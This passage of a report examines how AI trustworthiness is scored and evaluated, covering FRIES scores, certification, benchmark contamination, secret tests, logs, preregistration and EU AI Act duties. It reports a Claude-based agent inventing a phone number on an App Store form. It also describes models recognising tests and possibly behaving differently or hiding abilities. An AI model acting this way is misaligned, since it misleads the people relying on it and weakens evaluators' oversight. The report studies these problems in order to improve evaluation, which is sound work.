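*Benchmarking Trust*, by Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, gives the most explicit method for producing a single score. The method is called FRIES, which stands for fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. It adapts failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rate what could go wrong with a product.

A rater picks one to three risks for each property from a list and gives each risk three ratings from 0 to 10. High ratings are always good. An occurrence (O) of 10 means the risk cannot happen, a significance (S) of 10 means the harm would be negligible, and a detection (D) of 10 means someone would certainly notice. The score for a risk is

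∛(O × S × D).

The rater averages the risk scores for each property, then combines the five properties in a weighted sum, with a default weight of 0.2 each. Because a risk's score is calculated by multiplying its ratings, one bad rating lowers it more than it would lower an average. Ratings of 9, 9 and 1 give 4.3, while their average is 6.3. But the properties are added, so a high score on one can still offset a low score on another.

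Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* applies the method to a system that selects job applicants.

| Property | Risk | O | S | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | User input leads to biased decisions | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.11 |
| Robustness | Repeated runs give different outputs | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5.19 |
| Integrity | The system does not state its uncertainty | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6.87 |
| Explainability | Stakeholders cannot validate decisions | 8 | 3 | 9 | 6.00 |
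| Safety | Control of access to the model is inadequate | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5.52 |

The institute reports an overall score of 6.24 out of 10, which it considers slightly above average. It does not state the weights. Equal weights would give 6.14. If every property had a weight of at least 0.1, the total could range only from 5.67 to 6.63, so in this example the ratings matter more than the weights.

The ratings are opinions that people can give without running a test. The example rates the harm from biased decisions as 5, or "moderate". An applicant whom the system wrongly rejected might choose 1, "extremely severe", which would lower the equally weighted total to 5.55. If she chose 0, "unacceptable", the total would drop to 0 under the institute's description of the rules. The algorithm that Rutinowski and colleagues printed would set only the fairness score to 0, giving a total of 4.72.

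In a test of how far raters agree, ten people who work with machine learning scored three datasets and three models. The averages look sensible. LARa, a set of movement recordings from warehouse work whose subjects had all consented, got the highest score, 6.89. DukeMTMC, which its creators withdrew because it showed pedestrians filmed without their knowledge, got the lowest, 3.12. But individual ratings of DukeMTMC ranged from 0 to at least 5, and safety ratings for the image recognition model YOLO covered nearly the whole scale. Participants also found it hard to tell a 4 from a 5.

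Rutinowski and colleagues see enough overlap to call the method reliable, but acknowledge that the study was small. Two raters would probably agree that LARa is more trustworthy than DukeMTMC. But if two products each had only one rater, a half-point difference would mean very little. All ten raters came from the same field, so the study doesn't show whether a lawyer or a job applicant would agree with them.

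In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues try to reduce this subjectivity with algorithms that search engines developed to rank web pages. They draw a network of links between the expert group's requirements and the parts of an AI system, mark some points as trusted and let trust spread along the links. In their hypothetical example, traceability scored 0.48 when they marked it and two related aspects as trusted, and 0.11 when they marked three parts of the system instead. The result still depends on people's judgement, but a buyer would find it harder to see where that judgement was applied.

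### Properties that have no common unit

Confiance.ai, a French government-funded programme on AI for safety-critical industries, approached the problem with multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with. Evaluators can still place each of its attributes on a scale.

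The method has four steps. First, the evaluators arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and specific attributes at the tips. Second, they choose a metric or assessment method for each tip. Third, they convert each result to a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1, based on what the stakeholders want. Finally, they combine these degrees into an overall value. For the CV ranker, the third step might mean asking the employer and applicants how much worse a ten-place gap in rank is than a five-place gap.

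A weighted sum treats the attributes as independent, but they often aren't. Fairness on ordinary CVs is worth little if a small change in formatting makes the ranker unfair. Mattioli and colleagues therefore suggest the Choquet integral, which can reward systems that do well on two properties at once. A simple version for one linked pair is

score = weighted sum − ½ × I × |fairness − robustness|,

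where I expresses how much the two properties depend on each other. With equal weights and I = 0.3, system A scores 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64 and system B scores 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67. The tie breaks in favour of the more balanced system because, as *BACQ* (2024) explains in a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, the worse score penalises the better one.

This method requires more judgements. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) points out that, in the full version, the number of values to set grows exponentially with the number of criteria. It would be 126 for the expert group's seven requirements. Allowing only pairs to interact reduces this to seven weights and 21 values for the pairs, which is still a lot to ask of a hiring manager. Another drawback, noted in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013),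 is that all the criteria must be on a common scale. The method deals with properties that depend on each other, but the stakeholders still have to decide how much privacy is worth a given amount of fairness.

In 2023 the final step was still work in progress. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) based it on tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. Gonzalez, who had worked on that paper, then presented new trust metrics with Cantat and Pasini in *Introducing RUM* (2025), which describes many of them as "non-aggregative", meaning that they don't combine.

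### The case for independent certification

The strongest argument for a label is that it could give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Digital Trust Council, July 2026) that a company that spends heavily on safety can't prove its product is better than a rival's that is marketed the same way. Buyers then discount everyone's claims equally, and the spending doesn't pay off. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

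They reviewed ten existing laws, standards and tools. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, and only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, gave buyers a strong signal. They propose independent certification that meets five requirements:

1. **Comparable results:** the results are standardised, so that buyers and governments can rank systems.
2. **Deployed systems:** the assessment covers the system in use, including its users and the organisation around it, and continues after release.
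3. **Benefits as well as risks:** higher grades require evidence of good outcomes, such as better access to a service.
4. **Independent governance:** the certifier has no conflict of interest with the AI industry.
5. **A signal the market can read:** the result is simple enough to influence purchases and investment.

One of their models is LEED, a rating system for green buildings that awards four levels of certificate and doesn't demand perfection on any single criterion. Another is SOC 2, a voluntary data security standard that became almost compulsory because large customers began to require it. They admit that an AI certificate would change little if buyers ignored it, so they want it built into procurement rules, investment checks and insurance prices.

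The proposal leaves the hardest choices open, including which outcomes to measure and what each grade would require. Its first two requirements are also hard to meet together. A certificate for a CV ranker as one retailer uses it, with trained recruiters checking every rejection, is little help in judging a firm that automatically rejects the bottom half of applicants. Certifying the product alone makes comparison easier, but the certificate then no longer describes a deployed system. A badge on a website would not show which of the two had been certified.

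Vendors would also optimise for the label. Under equal weights, a gain of 0.1 counts the same for every property, so the vendor of system A could raise the system's fairness from 0.9 to 1.0 instead of improving its poor robustness, if that was cheaper. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that companies treat the legal minimum as the goal, and the same companies could easily treat the threshold for a gold certificate that way.

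### Thresholds, profiles and labels with evidence

If a system has to reach a minimum score on every property to pass, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. The paper on financial documents recommends using a total only to rank the systems that pass. Choosing the minimums still takes judgement. If the minimum is 0.6 for every property, only system B passes, but if it is 0.7 for fairness and 0.5 for the rest, only system A does. Still, people can debate whether a fairness score of 0.6 is high enough more easily than whether a weight should be 0.25.

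Thresholds can also turn a tiny difference in one component into a large difference in the total. *AgentAudit* combines ten component scores into a total out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or less. If all ten components counted equally, an agent with 30 for security and 100 for everything else would score 93, but lowering its security score to 29.9 would reduce the total to 30. An evaluator therefore needs to know the margin of error before failing a system that falls just short of a threshold.

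A profile reports each property separately, with no total, so it can show differences between systems that perform equally well. In the *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, a Confiance.ai test of AI for inspecting welds, two solutions had identical scores for performance and generalisation, but one did much better on robustness and monitoring. A profile can also show where a model with a low combined score is strong. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) measured how AI models affect people, and GLM-5.2 came near the bottom on the combined positive measures but first on those for supporting creativity.

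The drawback is that readers have to weigh the properties themselves. A manager comparing the profiles of A and B will still choose one, perhaps by giving the most weight to whichever property is listed first.

A label can link to the evidence behind it. AgentAudit's report includes the ten component scores, a confidence value for each and the full record of what the agent did, so buyers with different priorities can change the weights and critics can look for mistakes. Many people will read only the headline, so it should include the most important limits. For system B, the headline could give the version tested and report that the product met the minimum for fairness, robustness and privacy when recruiters reviewed every rejection, but that nobody had tested it on CVs with career breaks.

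## Where do the four requirements work against each other?

If the employer published its 500 pairs of CVs, its script and every log, anyone could check or repeat the test. But a vendor could also train its product on the CVs, and if the employer had included some real applications, the logs would reveal applicants' personal details.

Improving an evaluation on one requirement often makes it worse on another. For example, a generic test can miss what matters in a particular use, and automated tests tend to focus on what a machine can easily score. Publishing test items, keeping a test fixed, controlling its conditions and releasing full logs also have drawbacks, though evaluators can reduce them.

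### Published items end up in training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them in training and later score well by recalling them, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. The training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Developers may fine-tune a model on question sets that contain similar items, or add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Filtering out exact copies does not remove paraphrases.

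A controlled experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on benchmark items can raise scores. The researchers trained a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and it averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. When they trained the same model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every item in those benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%. Fewer than 4,000 contaminated entries produced more than half the gain from using 80 times as much clean data.

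Contamination is much harder to measure in a model that someone else trained. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 55-study review that found no consistently reliable way to detect it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a method that can miss contamination but gives strong evidence when it finds some. The researchers gave four base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched, and none of it had been in the prompt.

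Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake ("examble"), and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

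This adjustment may lower scores too much, because a model might have answered some leaked items correctly anyway. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval was 3.7%, which means it solved all six problems that were not flagged as leaked. The OpenBookQA figures imply that it answered about 97% of the unflagged questions correctly, compared with 99% of the flagged ones. But the strict matching rule may have missed leaks among the unflagged questions. ERNIE's original scores are unreliable, but these data don't show what they would have been without contamination.

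The same paper tested two finished models on 89 familiar programming tasks with slightly altered requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, although the altered tasks may simply be harder. A more direct sign of contamination came from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden scoring tests, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. A language model identified these cases, and some may be lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

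### NIST's tests on secret data

The simplest way to prevent contamination is to keep the items secret. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to do this on a large scale. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models as a neutral third party. Developers can see how they compare with their rivals, and the owners of the data learn which models do best on their task.

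The programme began with three tests and results from one example model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on images from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on images of genetic variants and 3,000 on images of public safety incidents. All three tests measure how accurately a model does a task, so they cover only a small part of trustworthiness. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and eventually run hundreds of tests automatically.

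Outsiders will see each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty, but they won't be able to check whether the answer key is correct, whether some images are ambiguous, or whether the data resemble their own. Errors like those that outsiders found in τ-bench's airline tasks would distort the scores until NIST or the data's owner noticed. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Without seeing the test images, a hospital would find it hard to judge how far that warning applied to its own scans.

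A secret test can also become less secret with use. If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but outsiders cannot confirm that the developer complied.

Canada's AI Safety Institute suggests a compromise in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED). Evaluators would release some test items and keep the rest secret. If a model did much better on the public items than on the secret ones, contamination would be a likely cause. The institute adds that evaluators would have to keep a large proportion secret, because developers can use the released items to generate similar training data.

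Splitting a test also makes small amounts of contamination hard to detect. Suppose an evaluator publishes 250 items and keeps another 250 secret, and a model scores about 80% on each set. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 7 percentage points, so contamination that raised the public score by 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Models can recognise a familiar test

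A fixed test lets evaluators compare this year's systems with last year's, but it also gives developers a fixed target. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can optimise for any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark. Keeping the items secret does not fully prevent this, because a developer who knows the format can train on similar items.

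A system may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It might follow rules more carefully because it expects someone to check, follow them less carefully because it concludes that nobody will be hurt, or hide an ability. The test result would then poorly predict how the system behaves with real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can spot a test. It uses 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

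The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but Anthropic has since replaced it, so current models may be better.

These scores show how well a model can tell tests from real conversations when asked directly. It may not consider the question during an ordinary task, and it may not answer honestly. The models may also have been reacting partly to writing style, since in a separate comparison all six rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models. They also labelled real conversations as evaluations about half the time. A model that often suspects a test may behave much the same with real users as it does under evaluation.

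Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

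Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Finding none does not show that the model was unaware of being tested, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of what affects an answer, and some models write none. Li and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research in which models without written reasoning mentioned being evaluated less than 1% of the time but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

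Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also look there for awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six open-weight models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. The classifier might have picked up differences in wording that have nothing to do with testing. But Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing such internal signals altered safety-related behaviour, so at least some models seem to use them.

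No available method reliably removes evaluation awareness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any output in which a model refers to being tested, and to discuss how this awareness might affect the results. Evaluators can also make the test look more like ordinary use. The employer could mix its invented CVs into real batches of applications, where a ranking system would be less likely to detect them. But the other CVs in the batch would change each time, so another laboratory could not repeat the test exactly.

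### Realistic trials are hard to repeat

As a test gets closer to real use, the evaluator can control less of it. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this for agents and robots. Fixed questions are the easiest to repeat. Simulated environments depend on the versions of many pieces of software, and tests with real robots also vary with the hardware, its calibration and the people who step in.

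Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators should accept this loss for some purposes. In their "open-world evaluations", an agent attempts a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and people study its logs closely. People may also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

In the first trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was needed because the agent forgot where to find its login details.

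Although the agent succeeded, its logs showed that it had made up a phone number on Apple's form. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent had built a working app would have missed this, as well as the agent's ability to deal with Apple's paperwork.

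The researchers had also told the agent that it was being evaluated. They thought capable models would probably guess anyway, and that publishing the app would demonstrate the ability whether or not the agent knew about the test. This reasoning would not work for a test of honesty, because an agent might be honest only when it expects someone to check.

One success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since an agent that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single trial. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. At that price, estimating the success rate to within 10 percentage points could take about 96 attempts and $96,000, although the researchers think a better set-up could cut the cost about tenfold. The attempts would also send about 96 unwanted apps to Apple's reviewers.

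Even then, Apple could change its rules between attempts, and later agents might find a description of the trial online. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs so that others could check their analysis, but they acknowledge that this does not make the run repeatable. They also say that such trials cannot cleanly rank models. Open-world evaluations are therefore best used alongside controlled ones. A buyer could compare ten agents on a benchmark, then give the best two a few real tasks and read the full logs of what they do.

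### Full logs can reveal too much

A log may contain a customer's address, a vendor's confidential instructions to its model or a working method of attack. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should publish logs by default, but they expect companies to object on grounds of contamination, trade secrets and privacy. They propose anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts.

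Deleting names may not be enough to anonymise a log. *CatchBench* (2026) includes 1,187 records of tasks for AI agents, with the original descriptions replaced by lists of relevant terms because some contained contact details. A scan of the released records for seven patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers, found none, but *CatchBench* warns that this does not rule out identifying someone indirectly. For example, if an employer released the log of a system that ranks job applicants, a CV without a name might still describe the only female crane operator in a small town. If the employer removed her job history too, nobody could use the log to check whether the system had ranked her fairly.

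Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. *RedAct* (2026) describes software that rewrites an agent's log to hide private know-how. It replaces formulas, settings and code details with general descriptions but keeps the order of the steps, evidence of tool use, and the final answers. An outsider could still check the answers but not whether a hidden formula was right.

Some material, such as questions about making weapons, is too dangerous to publish even in part. For such material, Canada's AI Safety Institute would have evaluators publish how they created and checked the dataset, along with general information about the items and possibly some invented examples. ISED distinguishes among the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need to know exactly what went wrong to fix it.

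An evaluator can withhold a log and still let others detect later changes to it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording work by people and AI agents, suggests keeping sensitive files in encrypted storage and recording only a hash, a short code computed from the file. If someone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. But a matching hash does not show that the log was accurate or complete when the hash was recorded.

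Somebody also has to decide what is confidential. SecureBio, which assesses AI models, lets developers read its reports before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but it keeps control of the analysis and wording. This division is sensible because a developer knows which information is confidential but has an interest in hiding bad results.

### What each remedy gives up

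**An open protocol with secret items** prevents the public from inspecting most of the evidence. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, keeps its test set private and publishes only examples that are not in the test. Readers can see what kind of question it contains but cannot check the real items for wrong answers. This approach depends on the protocol being open, because without it outsiders cannot judge whether the test measures the right thing. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the US government had disclosed neither its framework for testing advanced models nor the metrics. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that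 had sued for them.

**Generating items from published templates** gives up some realism. The employer could write a CV template and have software fill in names, jobs and career breaks. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) generates small artificial internets from fixed seeds, numbers that determine every random choice the software makes. Anyone with the same seed and settings can recreate the same test, so an evaluator can publish the template in advance but keep the seed secret until after the run. Developers can still practise on the template, and the items vary only in the ways its author thought of.

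Changing the seed also makes scores less comparable. If a system has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, its scores on two sets of 100 items can differ by about 11 points through chance alone. With 1,000 items in each set, the figure is 3.5 points. Software can write the extra items, so larger sets add little expense unless the system is expensive to run.

**Releasing retired items on a schedule** delays transparency and makes it harder to compare results over time. Suppose an evaluator has 500 items and each year publishes the oldest 100 and replaces them. Critics can inspect a fifth of the test each year, but an item with a wrong answer could affect results for five years before anyone outside sees it. Tests from consecutive years share 400 items, while tests five years apart share none. The evaluator also has to write 100 good items every year.

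**Registering the plan before the run**, or preregistration, leaves evaluators less freedom to adapt. It is especially useful for secret tests, because selective reporting is harder to spot when outsiders cannot see the items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators document and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work on the model. Plans sometimes have to change, so *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations, calls for evaluators to document and justify any departure from the plan.

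*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested a stricter version for research that uses a language model to label data. The researcher registers the whole analysis, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can adjust the analysis to suit that model.

They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where there was nothing to find. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they compared people's food on two days to see whether a non-existent diet programme had worked. When a combination produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce one with the next model in 73.9% of cases in the first task and 72.7% in the second. In the preregistered trial, six of seven false findings disappeared.

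The threshold for a false finding was low. In the food task, a model that guessed at random would have crossed it about 31% of the time, so some of the findings that disappeared may have been due to luck rather than manipulation. Preregistration should prevent both, but more than a quarter of the false findings remained. In an evaluation, preregistration would suit an LLM judge better than the system under test, because a buyer wants results for a particular product and cannot wait for the next product.

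Registration also does not prove that the evaluator followed the plan. *PRML* is a system for registering claims about evaluations. Its developer says it can show that a plan existed at a certain time but cannot yet link that plan to evidence from the run.

**Having an independent party repeat the test in confidence** preserves reproducibility but requires everyone else to trust that party. It also roughly doubles the cost of the evaluation. If the test is as noisy as the tool-calling benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, one repeat would reveal only a very large discrepancy. If the answer key is faulty, a second evaluator who uses it will get the same wrong result. Besides repeating the test, the independent party should therefore read a sample of the items and logs, and publish how many it checked and how many faults it found.

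| Conflict | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public items let others check a test but contaminate training data | Publish the protocol and keep most items secret | Outsiders cannot check the secret items |
| | Generate new items from a public template | Less realism, and developers can practise on the template |
| A fixed test gives comparable scores but becomes familiar | Replace items regularly and publish the old ones | Faults stay hidden for longer, and scores from distant years share no items |
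| Controlled conditions are repeatable but unlike real use | Add a few open-world trials | The trials cannot be repeated exactly or rank systems reliably |
| Full logs let others check the evidence but may expose secrets | Publish redacted logs and have an independent party repeat the test | The public has to trust that party, and the cost roughly doubles |
| Secrecy makes selective reporting harder to notice | Register the plan before the run | Less freedom to adapt, and no proof that the run followed the plan |

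## What do laws and official guidance require?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a system that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so the vendor of the employer's CV ranker will have legal duties. For example, from December 2027 it will have to tell customers how accurate the product is. But the Act does not set out how to measure accuracy or fairness.

Most other official documents on evaluation are voluntary. They include the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for developers of general-purpose models, and guidance from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each is relevant to some of the four requirements, but none is organised around them.

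| Requirement | Binding in the EU | Voluntary | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | High-risk systems must come with declared accuracy levels and metrics, from December 2027 at the earliest | Developers who sign the code give details to regulators and a summary to the public | A general duty to publish test items, protocols or logs |
| Reproducible | Developers must evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models with standardised protocols | The code asks for reproducible results, and other guidance explains what records to keep | A limit on how far two evaluators' results may differ |
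| Automated | Nothing specific | Two detailed guides to automated tests of language models | A minimum accuracy for LLM judges |
| Generic | The same duty to use standardised protocols | Advice to build tests from interchangeable parts | The agreed protocols themselves |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, urges providers to make this information clear and free of misleading statements.

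A declared accuracy figure can be true but of little use to a hospital. For example, a program that labels every screening scan healthy can be 99.4% accurate even though it misses every tumour. A regulator could object that this is not an appropriate level of accuracy for finding tumours, but without an agreed metric and threshold it would have to argue each case separately.

The Act leaves measurement methods to be developed later. It requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 compares this with EU law on weighing and measuring instruments. However, fairness has no reference equivalent to the known weight an inspector can use to test a shop's scales.

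These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and lending. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The reasons given include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

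A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that released a CV ranker in November 2027 and never redesigned it might therefore never have to declare its accuracy.

Even when the duties apply, the vendor of a CV ranker will assess its own compliance. The Act requires outside assessments for some systems, and only officially designated bodies can carry them out. Among the listed uses, these bodies currently deal only with biometric systems, such as face recognition.

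The amended Act also makes some fairness tests easier to run but harder to repeat. To check for bias against an ethnic group or people with disabilities, an evaluator may need sensitive data about real applicants, which EU privacy law normally restricts. Companies may now use such data to detect and correct bias if invented or anonymised data would not be good enough. But they may not share the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A university laboratory could therefore read the company's method but not re-run the test on the same applicants. The employer's invented CVs avoid this problem because they do not describe real people.

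### Standards that have yet to arrive

Technical standards could supply the missing measurement methods. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Many companies will therefore probably test what the standards specify. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that the postponement gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish the standards. The amending regulation calls on the Commission to have standards or other support ready in time, but if the standards are late again, providers will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

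An international testing standard may not be much more specific. Existing standards cover how an organisation manages AI (ISO/IEC 42001) and the general concepts of software testing (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1). NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a standard for testing and evaluating AI in any sector. NIST planned to write a first draft and give it to the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If that committee proposed the draft and the international subcommittee took it up, NIST would have no more influence over the final text than any other contributor.

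The outline describes only a framework of terms, concepts and processes, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for detailed technical rules. The proposed standard would therefore be generic, and evaluators could use it for any system. But like NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework, it would leave them to choose the tests.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission expects it to apply to only a few companies.

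The Act does not list the protocols that would qualify. The Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply, but signing it is voluntary and gives them no presumption of conformity. Companies that don't sign must still meet Article 55 another way.

Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to evaluations with three properties.

| Property | What it means in the code | Examples of how a company could show it |
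|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as possible under the test conditions, without flaws in the method that could undermine them | Large enough samples, statistical tests, keeping test items out of training data, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts |
| External validity | The results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test | A description of the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is |
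| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check them | A successful repeat by an independent party, peer review, secure release of the data, code and settings to the regulator, use of public tools and standards |

Companies can choose among these examples, and some are much stronger evidence than others. To show reproducibility, a company could cite the files it gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, even if nobody had repeated the test.

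The evidence for external validity can be even weaker. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in a test of short English prompts, and the company reports that real users also write long prompts in other languages. That warning would be honest and useful, but readers would still not know how often the model refuses harmful requests of that kind.

The code also does not require evaluations that work on other companies' models. Two companies could meet all three conditions while using different test items for the same risk, and the AI Office could not then tell from the scores which model was safer.

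The code is more specific about the effort an evaluation needs. Companies have to choose prompts and tools as skillfully as the people likely to misuse the model would, and test the model with the kind of tools it will have in use. Evaluation teams should have adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few or no safeguards, and enough computing power for repeated runs. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If companies followed these provisions, they would address a common complaint from outside evaluators, who often get limited access and little time.

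Regulators can see far more of the evidence than the public. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. They publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. In comments on draft rules for these evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed a provision for access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The draft would also give the Commission every level of access that the company's own employees have. This is much deeper access than the Act spells out, which is access through a software interface and through further technical means, such as source code.

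### Guidance from NIST and the international network

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, comes close to naming two of the four requirements. It calls for organisations to follow and document "objective, repeatable, or scalable" processes for testing and evaluation. Because of the "or", an organisation could read this as permission to run a large automated test that gives a different answer each time. NIST probably did not intend this, but the framework sets no minimum for any of the three qualities.

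*Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft released in January 2026, gives more practical advice. It is mainly for technical staff and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March. In July the international network's guidance still linked to the first public draft, so evaluators who cited AI 800-2 then were relying on provisional text. NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and has already published separate work on statistics (AI 800-3) and tailored assessments (TEVV-Athlon).

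The network's own guidance, from July 2026, builds on that draft and is for third-party evaluators. Much of it concerns reproducibility. For example, evaluators should keep full logs of both the model and any LLM judge, and number each version of a test so that readers can tell a bug fix from a change in design. The guidance also recommends checking an LLM judge against human judgements, but sets no minimum level of agreement.

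However, it covers only automated tests of language models, and mostly tests of what a model can do. The retailer that uses an AI agent to handle customer refunds would need answers to several questions outside its scope.

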